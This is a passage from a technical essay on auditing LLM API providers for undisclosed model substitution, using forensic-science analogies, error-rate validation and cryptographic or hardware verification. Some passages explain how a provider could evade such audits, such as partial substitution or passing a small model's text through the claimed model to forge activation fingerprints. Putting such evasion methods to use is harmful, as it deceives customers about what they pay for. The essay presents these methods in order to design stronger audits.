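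Chakraborty and Kidd (1991), in *Utility of DNA Typing in Forensic Work*, took the other side in the same month. They argued that a court's estimate must be valid but doesn't have to be exact, and that estimates favoring the defendant are acceptable. In their view, the existing data were good enough for the larger US racial groups.

The choice of database can matter. In an example from *Forensic genetics through the lens of Lewontin* (Jobling, 2022), a profile with three markers is about five times as common in a database of white Americans as in one of African Americans. Lewontin's interim proposal was to stop multiplying marker frequencies and count how often the whole profile appeared in the database. If it never appeared, the expert would assume a frequency of one divided by the size of the database. But a database of 1,000 people could then never support a ratio above 1,000, and Jobling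 writes that this would have undermined the usefulness of DNA evidence.

The eventual compromise, in the National Research Council's *The Evaluation of Forensic DNA Evidence* (1996), kept the multiplication and added a correction for shared ancestry, θ. This can be read as the probability that two copies of a gene in the same subgroup come from a recent common ancestor and are therefore identical. If a variant has a frequency of p in the broad population and one person in the subgroup has it, the probability that another copy from that subgroup matches is, in the simplest case,

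θ + (1 − θ)p

According to Jobling, the recommended θ was 0.01 for US populations in general and 0.03 for some small, isolated ones. With θ = 0.03, the correction raises a variant frequency of 20% only to 22.4%, but it raises a frequency of 1% to about 4%. The correction therefore matters most for rare variants, which would otherwise seem the strongest evidence.

### How closely models are related

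Language models share ancestry too, through common training data, fine-tuning and distillation. Shared ancestry can have a much larger effect on their answers than it has in human subgroups.

Zhang, Safronov and Martin (2026), in *Stemma*, compared Qwen-2.5-7B with its instruction-tuned version and with Qwen3-1.7B, which they count as unrelated although the same company made it. On 40 random multiple-choice questions, the tuned version preferred the same answer as the original 32 times, and the unrelated model did so 21 times. With these shares, the formula above gives a θ of about 0.58. On 40 questions chosen for being distinctive, the counts were 39 and 10, which gives 0.97. These are rough figures from two pairs of models, but they suggest that a small correction is not enough. The auditor has to collect replies from the claimed model's relatives and test them directly.

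A model's name only partly indicates which other models it resembles. When Gao and colleagues measured the distances between 13 models, those from the same family were usually closer together than those of the same size, which suggests that training data matters more than scale. The Llama 3 and 3.1 models were close to each other, but OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and a preview of its GPT-4 were not.

Testing model provenance, meaning whether one model derives from another, also requires choosing a population of models for comparison. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) compares the first token that two models give in reply to each of a set of random prompts. The test concludes that a model derives from a suspected parent only if it agrees with that parent significantly more often than with each of several control models. The controls provide an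 estimate of how often unrelated models agree.

The method's accuracy depends heavily on the controls. With 3,000 prompts and full control sets of 10 and 57 models, 90% to 95% of its positive verdicts were correct, and it found 80% to 90% of the true relationships. With only four controls, about 55% of its positive verdicts were correct in a benchmark of general-purpose models, and fewer than 10% in a more varied benchmark that included medical and coding models. Two coding models can agree simply because both write code, and an auditor whose controls are all general-purpose may mistake that agreement for shared ancestry.

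Using more prompts didn't solve this. In the varied benchmark, going from 500 prompts to 2,000 raised the share of true relationships found from 56% to 77%, but the share of correct verdicts fell from 95% to 92%. With more prompts, the test could also detect weaker similarities between models that had no parent–child relationship.

*Stemma* uses questions to which the source model consistently gives a wrong answer that unrelated models rarely give. Across 770 pairs drawn from 56 models, including some deliberately difficult Qwen pairs, it identified 87.8% of related pairs and wrongly linked 1% of unrelated ones. It did much better overall than Nikolić and colleagues' method, but most of the advantage disappeared when every model received its prompts in the same raw format.

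An audit needs to establish whether two models are the same, but *Stemma* tests whether they are related. It counts them as related if they are identical or linked by fine-tuning, merging, quantization or distillation. A provider that replaced the claimed model with a cheaper distilled version could therefore pass. A strong result would make an unrelated substitute unlikely, but the auditor would still need to test for related ones.

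### Who else could have been speaking

Voice examiners have considered whom to include in the relevant population. Hughes and Foulkes (2017), in *What is the relevant population?*, point out that if a defendant says his brother made the recording, the relevant population is just the brother. Close relatives do come up in practice, and Zhang, Morrison and Enzinger (2016), in *Use of relevant data, quantitative measurements, and statistical models*, calculated a likelihood ratio for a Chinese case involving two sisters. More often, the defense says only that someone else was speaking, and the expert has to decide who that might be.

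Hughes and Foulkes measured how much this decision matters, using the vowel in "hi" and "bye". They compared 40 men who spoke standard southern British English, using two reference groups of 32 speakers each. One group was entirely southern, and the other also included men from Derby, Manchester and Newcastle. When two samples came from different men, the evidence that they differed was on average about 10,000 times as strong with the southern group. Two southerners seem more alike when judged against the mixed group, partly because they share a regional accent. Similarly, an auditor who calibrates a similarity score on models from dozens of developers may mistake two Qwen releases for the same model.

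A narrower population isn't always safer. In earlier work, Hughes and Foulkes found that a narrow but wrong population performed considerably worse than a general one. They suggest reporting a range of conclusions under different assumptions about the population.

The choice of alternatives should also reflect how a case reaches the expert. In *Database selection for forensic voice comparison*, Morrison, Ochoa and Thiruvaran (2012) note that investigators submit two recordings only if they already sound similar. The fair comparison is therefore with other speakers whose recordings sound similar enough that someone would have submitted them. Likewise, a provider that wants to avoid complaints will choose a substitute that customers might mistake for the claimed model. Drawing alternatives at random from a public repository would make the evidence for the provider look too strong, because many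 of the models there are tiny or obsolete.

Researchers have also disputed whether the evidence itself may be used to narrow the population. In an example from Hughes and Rhodes (2018), an examiner assumes that a shoe print came from a Nike Air Max and compares the suspect's shoe only with others of that model. The comparison leaves out the value of knowing that the print came from a Nike Air Max at all. Hicks and colleagues therefore objected to experts using a speaker's accent to narrow the population unless both sides agree on what the accent is. Morrison, Enzinger and Zhang, in *Refining the relevant population in forensic voice comparison*, replied that Hicks and colleagues had misunderstood how voice comparison works in practice.

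An auditor can largely avoid the dispute by reporting two ratios. One measures how strongly the replies point to the Qwen family, and the other measures how strongly they favor the claimed release over other Qwen models.

### The Mayfield case and searches for a match

After the Madrid train bombings in March 2004, the FBI searched its database for a fingerprint that Spanish police had found on a bag of detonators. The search returned 20 candidates, according to ABC News' *FBI Problems Led to Wrongful Terror Arrest*. One was Brandon Mayfield, an American lawyer. Three FBI examiners and an expert chosen by Mayfield's own attorneys concluded that the print was his, but it belonged to Ouhnane Daoud.

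The Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General (2006), in *A Review of the FBI's Handling of the Brandon Mayfield Case*, investigated the error. The first examiner had marked 15 features that the print appeared to share with Mayfield's. Other examiners later used ten of the same features to identify Daoud. The Office found no earlier report of prints from different people sharing more than eight or nine such features.

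Such a close resemblance would be an extraordinary coincidence in a comparison with one suspect. But a search of a huge database returns the closest prints it finds, so if the true source is missing, the results are the prints most likely to mislead an examiner. One fingerprint examiner told the investigators that he had seen 25 to 30 mistaken identifications in 14 years on a certification board, and that all but one had begun with a computer search.

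A search through a library of models carries the same risk. If each of 165 unrelated models independently has a 1% chance of resembling the endpoint as closely as the best match does, there is an 81% chance that at least one will (1 − 0.99¹⁶⁵). An auditor who reports the best match as if it were the only model tested greatly overstates the evidence. Testing only that match on newly collected replies would expose most chance resemblances.

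Fresh replies don't help much if the match is a close relative of the model that answered. Jobling notes the same problem in inferring ancestry from DNA, where people from a population missing from the reference data tend to be assigned to a neighboring one. If the substitute is a fine-tuned model that nobody has cataloged, the search will probably return its parent model, and more replies may only make the wrong answer look more certain.

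The FBI examiners also reasoned backward from Mayfield's prints to the Madrid print. The investigators found that the examiners had marked five features on the Madrid print with little or no support from the print itself. The first examiner had entered none of the five when he searched the database, before he saw Mayfield's prints. An auditor can make the same mistake by reading the suspected substitute's replies before deciding which quirks of style count as evidence.

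### A procedure for choosing alternatives

The auditor can build the population in five steps, completing the first three before seeing any of the endpoint's replies:

1. List the models the provider had the means to use. Start with its own catalog, then add models with public weights and those it could buy from another company. Remove any that couldn't handle the requests, for example because they can't read images.
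2. Note the motive for each one, such as a lower cost or spare machines already running it. Include the previous release, smaller models from the same family, and distilled or fine-tuned versions. Then specify the share of requests and the settings, because a substitute that answers every request is a different hypothesis from one that answers a tenth of them.
3. Give each alternative a weight, and reserve some weight for models that aren't on the list.
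4. Collect replies from every alternative to the same prompts, and calculate a separate ratio for each.
5. Report all the ratios along with the combined one, and explain how the combined ratio would change with other weights.

The table applies this to the 20 random numbers. The rates and weights are illustrative, and for now nothing is reserved for unlisted models.

| Alternative | How often the endpoint would answer 42 | Weight | Ratio in favor of the claimed model |
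|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap unrelated model, every request | 10% | 20% | 3.3 million |
| Cheap unrelated model, one request in ten | 55% | 20% | 1.1 |
| Previous release, every request | 55% | 20% | 1.1 |
| Smaller model from the same family, every request | 40% | 30% | 5.1 |
| Model distilled from the claimed one, every request | 50% | 10% | 1.5 |

The combined ratio is about 2.1. Even if the auditor raised the first weight to 80% and shrank the others in proportion, the ratio would be only 8.2. The cheap model is easy to rule out if it answers every request, but if it answers only one in ten, it is as hard to detect as the previous release. The choice of substitute also made a large difference in the API-TAIL trials.

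The auditor can better distinguish the claimed model from its close relatives by finding prompts that they answer differently. In one benchmark, Nikolić and colleagues found a pair of models that gave the same first token on 64% of random prompts, but on only 16% of prompts selected to separate similar models. Suppose the claimed model names a heron half the time when asked for an animal, and the previous release does so a tenth of the time. If 10 of 20 replies name a heron, the evidence favors the claimed model over the previous release by about 27,000 to 1. A prompt that separates these two may not separate the claimed model from its distilled version, so the auditor needs to check each close relative separately.

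### Missing and unreleased models

The reserve for unlisted models limits how strongly an audit can support the provider. An unlisted model that behaves exactly like the claimed one on the chosen prompts has a ratio of 1. If the auditor gives such a model a weight of 5%, the combined ratio can't exceed 20, even if the test rules out every listed alternative. An honest report would give both the ratio for the listed models and the amount by which such a model would lower it.

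Leaving out an alternative model matters less when the replies don't fit the claimed model, because adding one that explains them better would strengthen the case for substitution. The provider's best defense would be to show that the replies fit a legitimate configuration the auditor had overlooked.

The reserve should be larger when the provider is also the developer, because a developer may have models that no outsider can sample, such as the private variants that Meta tested before launching Llama 4. A reseller usually has access only to models that others can also use, so the auditor can make a more complete list of alternatives.

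### Where the forensic analogy fails

Unlike a person, a model can be copied exactly. Anyone can copy its weights and give the file a new name. Under the same settings, no prompt can distinguish the copy from the original, so the likelihood ratio is exactly 1. A customer who gets the right weights under another name isn't harmed, but an auditor who reports that "model B answered" may have named the wrong model. Light fine-tuning can also produce any number of near copies, so there is no minimum distance between two different models.

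The substitute is also more likely to be related to the claimed model than the true culprit in most criminal cases is to be related to the suspect, because a provider can choose a model for its resemblance to the claimed one. Counting existing models, as a geneticist counts profiles in a database, is therefore a poor way to weight the alternatives, and the provider's costs and opportunities are a better guide.

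An auditor with access to two related models can measure the differences between them very precisely, because the auditor can keep collecting replies.

New models also appear every month, so a list of alternatives goes out of date much faster than a DNA database. The auditor should therefore date the list. If a developer releases a new model a month after the audit, the developer may already have been using that model under the old name during the audit. The auditor can then test the saved replies against the new model.

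## Measuring how often the method is wrong

The likelihood ratio for a flag can be 25 times higher if the auditor assumes a false-alarm rate of 0.2% instead of 5%, so the rate has to be measured. Fingerprint examiners testified in court for about a century before anyone properly measured how often they were wrong.

### How forensic science came to measure errors

A former head of the FBI's fingerprint unit testified to an error rate of one in 11 million cases. The FBI had made 11 million identifications in 11 years and knew of one mistake. That rate is accurate only if every mistake came to light, but examiners rarely learn the true answer in real cases.

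DNA testing began to show whether forensic matches were correct. In 2002, the FBI used it to recheck hairs that its scientists had matched under a microscope, and found that 11% of the matches were between hairs from different people. In *Strengthening Forensic Science in the United States* (2009), the National Research Council concluded that much forensic evidence reached trials without "any meaningful scientific validation, determination of error rates, or reliability testing".

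The President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST) recounts this history in *Forensic Science in Criminal Courts* (2016) and sets a standard for validation. If a method relies on an examiner's judgment, PCAST accepts only black-box studies as proof that it works. In these studies, many examiners compare samples whose true sources only the organizers know, and the organizers count the wrong answers. Experience, certificates and agreement among practitioners can't replace such a study. PCAST wants the rate of false matches to be below 5%, and it wants experts to report the upper 95% confidence bound, which is the highest rate that the data reasonably allow. After 100 tests without an error, for example, the true rate could still be as high as 3%.

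PCAST lets researchers validate each step of a method separately if the method is objective, meaning that it needs little or no human judgment. A model audit depends on judgment even when a program calculates the score, because the auditor chooses the prompts, the legitimate configurations and the alternative models, and those choices can change the verdict. Testing the whole audit as a black box is therefore safer than validating its steps separately.

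The error that leads to an innocent party being accused is a false match in a criminal case but a false mismatch in an audit. The forensic studies' false-positive rate therefore corresponds to an audit's false-alarm rate.

### What the studies of examiners found

Ulery and colleagues (2011) ran the FBI's black-box study of fingerprints, which PCAST describes in detail. Each of 169 examiners judged 100 of 744 pairs of prints. For the 224 pairs that came from different people, the researchers had searched 58 million fingerprints to find close lookalikes. The examiners declared 6 false matches in 3,628 conclusive comparisons of these pairs, a rate of 0.17% with an upper bound of 0.33%. They recognized 92.5% of the true matches.

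About seven months later, *Repeatability and Reproducibility of Decisions by Latent Fingerprint Examiners* retested 75 of the examiners on some of the same pairs. The retest included four pairs that an examiner had wrongly matched the first time, and nobody repeated the mistake.

A study by the Miami-Dade police found a much higher rate of 4.2%, or 42 false matches in 995 conclusive comparisons. Its researchers suspected that 35 of the 42 were clerical errors. Excluding those would reduce the rate to 0.7%, but PCAST objects to removing errors after seeing the results, and clerical errors also happen in real cases.

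Monson, Smith and Peters (2022), in *Accuracy of comparison decisions by forensic firearms examiners*, tested 173 volunteer firearms examiners on 8,640 comparisons of bullets and cartridge cases. The false-positive rate was 0.66% for bullets (95% confidence interval 0.3% to 1.4%) and 0.93% for cartridge cases (0.5% to 1.6%). The examiners missed true matches more often, at rates of 2.9% for bullets and 1.9% for cartridge cases.

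A small number of examiners made most of these errors. Monson and colleagues therefore used a statistical model that gives each examiner their own error rate. In an earlier study by the Ames Laboratory, 5 of the 218 examiners made 20 of the 22 false positives. Even an accurate average for the profession can therefore be far from the error rate of the examiner in a particular case.

### How to count inconclusive answers

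Examiners can also answer "inconclusive", and researchers disagree about how to count those answers when calculating the error rate. *Accuracy and reliability of forensic handwriting comparisons* (Hicklin, Eisenhart and colleagues, 2022) reported a false-positive rate of 3.1%. In 3,713 decisions about samples by different writers, examiners wrongly attributed the samples to one person 114 times.

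Kukucka (2022), in *On the (mis)calculation of forensic science error rates*, objects that the 3,713 decisions include 547 inconclusive ones. Hicklin and colleagues had called such answers neither correct nor incorrect, but keeping them in the total has the same effect as counting them as correct. Without them, the error rate is 3.6%. PCAST also excludes inconclusive answers, because the evidence against a defendant usually comes from a conclusive examination. It gives the example of a method that produces 990 inconclusive answers, 10 false matches and no correct answers. The method's error rate is 1% if the inconclusive answers are included and 100% if they are left out.

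One reason to count inconclusive answers as errors is that examiners can otherwise earn a perfect score by avoiding difficult decisions. In one FBI firearms study, examiners called 97% of the comparisons between different guns inconclusive and made no false positives. An inconclusive answer can also hurt an innocent suspect whom a correct exclusion would have cleared. But some samples contain too little information for any conclusion, and penalizing examiners for saying so would encourage them to guess.

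The table gives the error rate for different-source comparisons under each rule, calculated from the published counts.

| Study | Inconclusive counts as correct | Inconclusive left out | Inconclusive counts as an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fingerprints, FBI | 0.15% | 0.17% | 11% |
| Fingerprints, Miami-Dade | 3.0% | 4.2% | 32% |
| Handwriting | 3.1% | 3.6% | 18% |
| Firearms, Ames Laboratory | 1.0% | 1.5% | 35% |

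The choice of rule even changes which group ranks higher. The firearms examiners did better than the handwriting examiners under the first two rules but much worse under the third. Researchers should publish all the counts so that readers can apply the rule that suits their purpose.

Some model audits are also inconclusive. The IRIS study left out 54 of its 272 model pairs because the two models' scores were too similar. For the remaining pairs, it detected a 30% substitution in 85% of audits. If the omitted pairs count as misses, the detection rate falls to 68%, which is the figure a customer needs when deciding whether an audit is worth buying.

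### A testbed of six endpoints

Zhang and colleagues tested their own tools on endpoints whose true model they knew. Three endpoints were correctly labeled as GPT-5, Gemini-2.0-flash and DeepSeek-Reasoner. Three others had the same labels but ran GLM-4-9B, Gemini-2.5-flash and DeepSeek-Chat.

| Method | False alarms | Missed substitutions |
|---|---|---|
| LLMmap | 3% | 5% |
| Model Equality Testing | 4.67% | 18.67% |

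The researchers sent each endpoint 100 queries for LLMmap and 600 for Model Equality Testing. More queries to the same endpoint give a better estimate of how often the test is wrong there by chance, but no information about other providers' settings. Suppose nine in ten honest endpoints cause a false alarm 1% of the time, and the tenth has an unusual setting that causes one 50% of the time. The average rate is 5.9%. But a study that picks three endpoints at random has a 73% chance of including none with the unusual setting, and it would then report a rate of about 1%, even with a million queries.

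The IRIS study showed this kind of variation, as the false-alarm rate for one pair of models was more than 30 times the average. Forensic researchers have also drawn large datasets from few sources. According to Neumann, the developers of the fingerprint program FRStat took 1,996 of their similarity scores from the prints of 50 people.

Model Equality Testing's 4.67% is also close to what the researchers should have expected, since they set the cut-off at 5%.

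The 5% miss rate for LLMmap is probably too optimistic. Zhang and colleagues chose the three substitutions from patterns LLMmap had already reported at commercial resellers, so all three substitutes were in its library. PCAST criticizes firearms studies with the same flaw, which it calls a closed-set design. If the right gun is always among the candidates, an examiner can succeed by picking the closest match. Across four such studies, examiners made 2 false positives in 10,230 answers. In another study, which included some bullets whose gun was not among the candidates, the false-positive rate was 2.1% of conclusive answers. A fairer test of LLMmap would include substitutes missing from its library.

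The testbed shows that both tools can catch some real substitutions, so it works as the sanity check Zhang and colleagues describe, but it doesn't establish an error rate for the market.

### What 26 honest endpoints can establish

The evidence in *API-TAIL* is much broader. The researchers measured the false-alarm rate separately at 26 ordinary endpoints, and it stayed below their 10% limit at every one. Suppose a share f of all honest endpoints would exceed the limit. If the 26 were a random sample, the probability that they would all pass is (1 − f)²⁶. Setting this equal to 5% gives the upper bound:

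f = 1 − 0.05^(1/26) ≈ 0.11

Even with no failures in 26 endpoints, the test could fail on up to about 11% of honest endpoints. With three endpoints, as in the resellers study, the same calculation gives 63%. Lowering the bound below 5% would take 59 endpoints with no failures, and lowering it below 1% would take 299.

The 11% bound also depends on treating the two models in the study as interchangeable. The bound is 16% for the 17 Qwen endpoints alone and 28% for the nine Gemma endpoints alone. Endpoints that share software or an operator provide less information than the same number of unrelated ones.

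The researchers also set aside ten endpoints that served 4-bit weights, added a system prompt or ignored the temperature setting. At six of these, the test flagged more than 10% of audits for short or long replies. Excluding them was reasonable, because the researchers classified endpoints from documentation and a short probe, without using the audit results. But an auditor can rely on the 11% bound only for endpoints that pass the same screening.

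This uncertainty limits the likelihood ratio that the test can guarantee. For a 10% substitution, the ratio in the earlier table was 345, based on a power of 69% and a false-alarm rate of 0.2%. In the worst case consistent with the results from the 26 endpoints, the test would always flag 11% of honest endpoints, and the ratio would be about 6. As a rule of thumb, n honest endpoints without a false alarm can't by themselves guarantee a ratio above n/3. Guaranteeing 345 with this test would take about 1,500 endpoints.

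### Testing many endpoints at once

False alarms add up when an auditor tests many endpoints. With a false-alarm rate of 5%, an audit of 100 honest endpoints will wrongly flag five on average and has a 99% chance of flagging at least one.

Zhang and colleagues ran Model Equality Testing 66 times on their resellers' endpoints with a 5% cut-off. If every endpoint had matched the official one, they could have expected about 3 rejections. They got 40, so most of the differences must be real. To estimate the number of false alarms, suppose that all 26 passes came from endpoints that matched the official ones. About 95% of tests on matching endpoints should pass, so there would have been about 27 such tests in total. One or two of the 40 rejections would then be false alarms, though we can't tell which ones from the results.

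An auditor who plans to name companies publicly needs stricter control of false positives. Dividing an overall limit of 5% by the number of tests, as Gao and colleagues did with their 1%, leaves each of 100 tests a limit of 0.05%. In the earlier example of counting odd replies, the auditor flagged an endpoint with 8 or more out of 200 and caught a 5% substitution 66% of the time. Under the 0.05% limit, the auditor would need at least 13 odd replies to flag an endpoint, and the power would fall to about 11%.

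Testing the flagged endpoints again with new replies is usually better. If the auditor requires 8 odd replies in both rounds, power is 43%, and the expected number of false alarms among 100 honest endpoints drops from about five to 0.24. But a second round removes only errors due to chance. If an honest provider's unusual setting caused the first false alarm, it will probably cause another.

### Checking the likelihood ratios themselves

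If an auditor reports likelihood ratios, a validation study has to check whether the ratios are the right size, as well as whether the verdicts are correct. If the study includes equal numbers of honest and substituting endpoints and the ratios are well calibrated, ratios near 10 in favor of substitution should come from substituting endpoints about ten times as often as from honest ones.

A common overall measure is the log-likelihood-ratio cost:

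Cllr = ½ [ (1/Nₛ) Σᵢ log₂(1 + 1/LRᵢ) + (1/Nₕ) Σⱼ log₂(1 + LRⱼ) ]

Here i runs over the Nₛ substituting endpoints and j over the Nₕ honest ones. A method that always reports a ratio of 1, and so provides no information, has a cost of 1, while a perfect method has a cost of 0. A ratio that strongly favors the wrong conclusion adds a large penalty.

Suppose a method gives likelihood ratios of 20, 10, 5 and 0.5 for four substituting endpoints, and 0.05, 0.1, 0.2 and 2 for four honest ones. Its log-likelihood-ratio cost is 0.51. The auditor then adds a second test that always gives the same ratio as the first, and mistakenly multiplies the two, which squares every ratio. With a threshold of 1, there is still one false alarm and one miss, but the cost rises to 0.60 because the two misleading ratios have become more extreme, going from 0.5 to 0.25 and from 2 to 4.

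A Tippett plot shows where such problems occur. The horizontal axis gives the likelihood ratio, usually on a logarithmic scale. One curve shows the share of honest endpoints with a ratio at least that high, and another shows the same for substituting endpoints. Before the squaring, the honest and substituting curves are at 25% and 75% for a ratio of 1, and at 0% and 50% for a ratio of 10.

The honest curve also provides a check on the likelihood ratios. A correct likelihood ratio averages 1 across honest endpoints, so at most one in k of them can have a ratio of k or higher. If 4% of the honest endpoints in a large study have ratios above 100, the method overstates the evidence.

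### A validation study for model audits

The table applies PCAST's requirements to model audits. The numbers are illustrative.

| Requirement | Study design |
|---|---|
| Samples that represent real cases | 300 honest endpoints with varied hardware, software and settings, and 300 that substitute in 5% to 100% of replies. Substitutes include previous releases, smaller relatives, fine-tuned copies and models missing from the auditors' libraries. |
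| Enough samples | One verdict per endpoint in the main analysis. With no false alarms among the 300 honest endpoints, the upper bound is 1%. With five, it is about 3.5%. |
| Hidden answers | Code names for all endpoints, and a different share of honest ones for each auditor. |
| A plan fixed in advance | Prompts, configurations, thresholds, and rules for missing replies and inconclusive results. |
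| Independent organizers | A laboratory that doesn't sell models and didn't develop any of the tests. |
| Open data | All replies, scores and software, published after the study. |
| More than one study | A second group repeats the work with its own endpoints and prompts. |

The organizers should also have several auditors test some of the same endpoints, and have each auditor repeat some tests. This would show how much the verdict depends on the auditor and how much on chance.

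At the prices in *API-TAIL*, 600 audits of 200 requests each would cost less than $100 in fees. Finding 600 endpoints whose model the organizers know for certain would be much harder. For open models, they can rent machines and install the weights themselves. For secret models, they can only forward requests to the developer, so the study can validate checks on resellers but not on the developer's own service. The endpoints also need to differ from one another. If 30 operators each ran ten identical endpoints, the 300 would give little more information than 30, and the bound would be closer to 10% than to 1%.

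Auditors may be more careful when they know they are being tested. PCAST suggests mixing test samples into examiners' ordinary casework. The organizers of a model study could likewise set up endpoints that serve the advertised model, run them under ordinary company names, and have customers request routine audits of them. The auditors would not learn which audits were tests until they had submitted their reports.

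The study also needs updating when new models appear. Model Equality Testing's power against 8-bit weights fell sharply from Llama-3 8B to its successor, so error rates measured on one release may not apply to the next. For each new claimed model, the organizers could run a smaller study with at least 59 honest endpoints, using the previous release as one of the substitutes. If no honest endpoint caused a false alarm, the upper bound on the false-alarm rate would be just below PCAST's 5% maximum.

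A reasonable schedule would be a full study every year, a smaller one after each major model release or update to a popular inference engine, and blind tests of a few honest endpoints every month. The monthly tests would catch gradual changes like those that made some of the *KBF* fingerprints outdated. Until a new release has been studied itself, an auditor should say which older model the quoted error rate comes from.

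## What can be verified when the provider cooperates

A provider that wants to show an auditor which model it runs can share the random numbers used to generate its replies, run the model on a chip that reports what it has loaded, or supply a mathematical proof that particular weights produced a reply. The auditor can then often check a single reply, whereas most behavioral tests need dozens or hundreds.

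### Rerunning a reply with the same random numbers

*DiFR* removes most of the random variation between replies by having the provider and the auditor use the same seed, the number from which a computer generates its random draws. Most modern inference engines choose a token by adding random noise to every token's score and taking the highest total. If token i has score zᵢ and noise gᵢ, the engine chooses the token with the largest value of

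zᵢ + T·gᵢ

where T is the temperature. If the noise follows what statisticians call a Gumbel distribution, each token wins with exactly the probability that the temperature formula gives it. The seed fixes the noise, so if both sides run the same model with the same settings, they can disagree only when rounding shifts the scores enough to change the winner.

In Token-DiFR, the auditor runs the prompt and the finished reply through their own copy of the model. At each position, they add the noise to each token's score and subtract the returned token's total from the highest total. Suppose that at T = 1 two tokens have scores of 2.0 and 1.5 and noise of 0.3 and 1.1. Their totals are 2.3 and 2.6, so the provider should return the second token. If it does, the difference is zero. A 4-bit copy of the model might score the same tokens 2.2 and 1.3. With the same noise, it would choose the first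 token, and the auditor would record a difference of 0.3. The auditor averages these differences over many tokens and flags the provider if the average is larger than an honest provider's hardware would produce.

The researchers tested this on three open models with 8 to 30 billion weights, collecting about a million tokens for each configuration. More than 98% of an honest provider's tokens matched the auditor's exactly. 300 tokens were enough to distinguish 4-bit weights from 16-bit ones almost perfectly, with a false-alarm rate of at most 1%. Storing the model's working memory of earlier tokens in 8 bits is a subtler shortcut, and detecting it typically took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens.

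Rounding differences still made some changes hard to distinguish from honest operation. For the largest model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, the standard score could reliably distinguish a temperature of 1.1 from 1.0 when both sides used the same hardware and software, but not when the honest configurations included different graphics cards. Another inference engine running the correct weights differed from the reference about as much as the 8-bit shortcut did, so the researchers left it out of their main set of honest configurations. An auditor who uses Token-DiFR therefore still needs a list of legitimate configurations.

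A simpler check measures how probable the replies are on average. A provider can fool it by adjusting the temperature of a 4-bit model until the average matches the expected value. Token-DiFR still detected the 4-bit model after this adjustment.

One long reply can be enough to expose a 4-bit model, which makes partial substitution much easier to catch. If a provider diverts 1% of requests to such a model, a random sample of 299 replies has a 95% chance of including at least one diverted reply. The auditor would need a false-alarm rate below 1% per reply, though, because at 1%, 299 replies from the correct model would cause about three false alarms.

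Token-DiFR only requires the provider to use an agreed seed. The auditor's check takes less computation than generating the reply, because a model can process a finished text three to five times as fast as it can write one. At temperature zero there is no random noise, so anyone with an open model's weights can run the check without the provider's help. If the weights are secret, the developer has to give a copy to an auditor it trusts, and customers have to trust that auditor's report.

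### Fingerprints of the model's internal state

A provider can also send a compressed record of the intermediate numbers, or activations, that the model computes on the way to each token. *TopLoc* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) proposed an early version, which records the positions and values of the 128 largest activations in the model's final layer. The auditor reruns the text and compares the resulting activations with the record. *DiFR* proposed an alternative, Activation-DiFR, which multiplies the full list of activations by a random matrix to produce a much shorter list. Similar activations give similar short lists, so the auditor can compare the short lists instead of the full ones.

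Activations reveal small changes even when the chosen token stays the same. Activation-DiFR needed two tokens to detect 4-bit weights almost perfectly. *DiFR* reports that TopLoc failed to detect quantization with its original threshold, which is the same for every model. With thresholds fitted to each model, TopLoc also detected 4-bit weights from a few tokens, but it generally had to send more data than Activation-DiFR. In a hard test involving the 8-bit shortcut and two types of graphics card, Activation-DiFR needed 7.25 bytes per token, and TopLoc needed 32 for similar accuracy.

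Matching activations show that the claimed model processed the text, but another model may have written it. A provider could have a small model write the reply, run the claimed model over the finished text, and send a valid fingerprint. If processing a finished text takes a third to a fifth as much computation as writing it, a provider whose small model needs very little could still cut its total computation by more than half. *DiFR* argues that the provider would save nothing because it still has to run the claimed model, but this seems too optimistic. Also checking the tokens against a shared seed would detect the substitution.

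### Hardware that reports what it is running

Secure hardware lets a customer check a service without anyone outside it holding the weights. The usual procedure, called remote attestation, has four steps:

1. The chip maker builds a secret key into each chip and publishes a certificate for the matching public key.
2. When the provider starts the service, the chip computes a checksum of the software it loads, and that software computes a checksum of the weights.
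3. The customer sends a random number. The chip signs a report that contains this number, to show that the report is new, along with the checksums.
4. The customer verifies the signature with the maker's certificate and compares the checksums with the published ones.

The report can also include an encryption key that exists only inside the protected part of the machine. Without this key, the provider could show the customer a genuine report from one machine and answer from another.

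Cai and colleagues recommend secure hardware partly because it slows a model down only modestly. Nvidia's H100 chips already support attestation, but according to noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, the protection does not cover sophisticated physical attacks. This gap is serious here because the provider, which has a motive to cheat, may keep the machine in its own building. The customer also has to trust the chip maker to protect its signing keys and to have designed the chip correctly.

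A checksum identifies a program but doesn't show what it does. If the approved software contains a rule that forwards some requests to another machine, the report will still look normal. Someone therefore has to read the code and confirm that it produces the published checksum.

### A proof for each request

FlashProve, which Anthropic released in November 2026, uses cryptography so that the customer doesn't have to trust a chip. The provider publishes a commitment, a short code that ties the provider to one set of weights. After answering a request, the provider can produce a proof that those weights lead to that output. The customer checks the proof on an ordinary processor and learns nothing about the weights, although the model's architecture is public.

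Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) calls judging a model from its output alone "unreliable". This is fair for reading a few replies, but too harsh for a well-calibrated test of whether the provider has replaced the whole model.

The test model was Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion weights and uses about 17 billion of them for each token. The figures below come from Pogorelec (2026), *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, and 孙 (2026), *17秒验明AI“真身”！Anthropic开源可证明推理系统，能抓模型调包*, which summarizes the technical report.

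| Step | Time | Data for the customer |
|---|---|---|
| Commit to the weights | 39 minutes, once for about 16 million requests | About 6.5 MB, once |
| Prove requests on one H100 | 58 seconds for one request, or 223 seconds for a batch of 24 | About 19 MB per request |
| Check a proof | 17 seconds on 24 processor threads, or 21 seconds on one | None |

Each request could contain at most 1,024 tokens, including the prompt. The provider used a public 4-bit version of the model, converted to whole-number arithmetic. According to 孙, each proof in the main test covered only the first output token. It showed that the committed model gave this token the highest score, making it the token the model would choose at temperature zero. In a second test, each proof covered every token of the reply, and proving took no measurable extra time. The rate was about 39 tokens per second counting only the reply,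 or 110 counting everything in the window.

Proving took 72 times as much GPU time as normal processing of the same requests, and 94 times as much at the heaviest load tested. This baseline is the time the model takes to read the tokens as input. Writing tokens takes longer, so if the ratio of three to five from *DiFR* also applies here, proving would take roughly 15 to 30 times as much GPU time as writing them.

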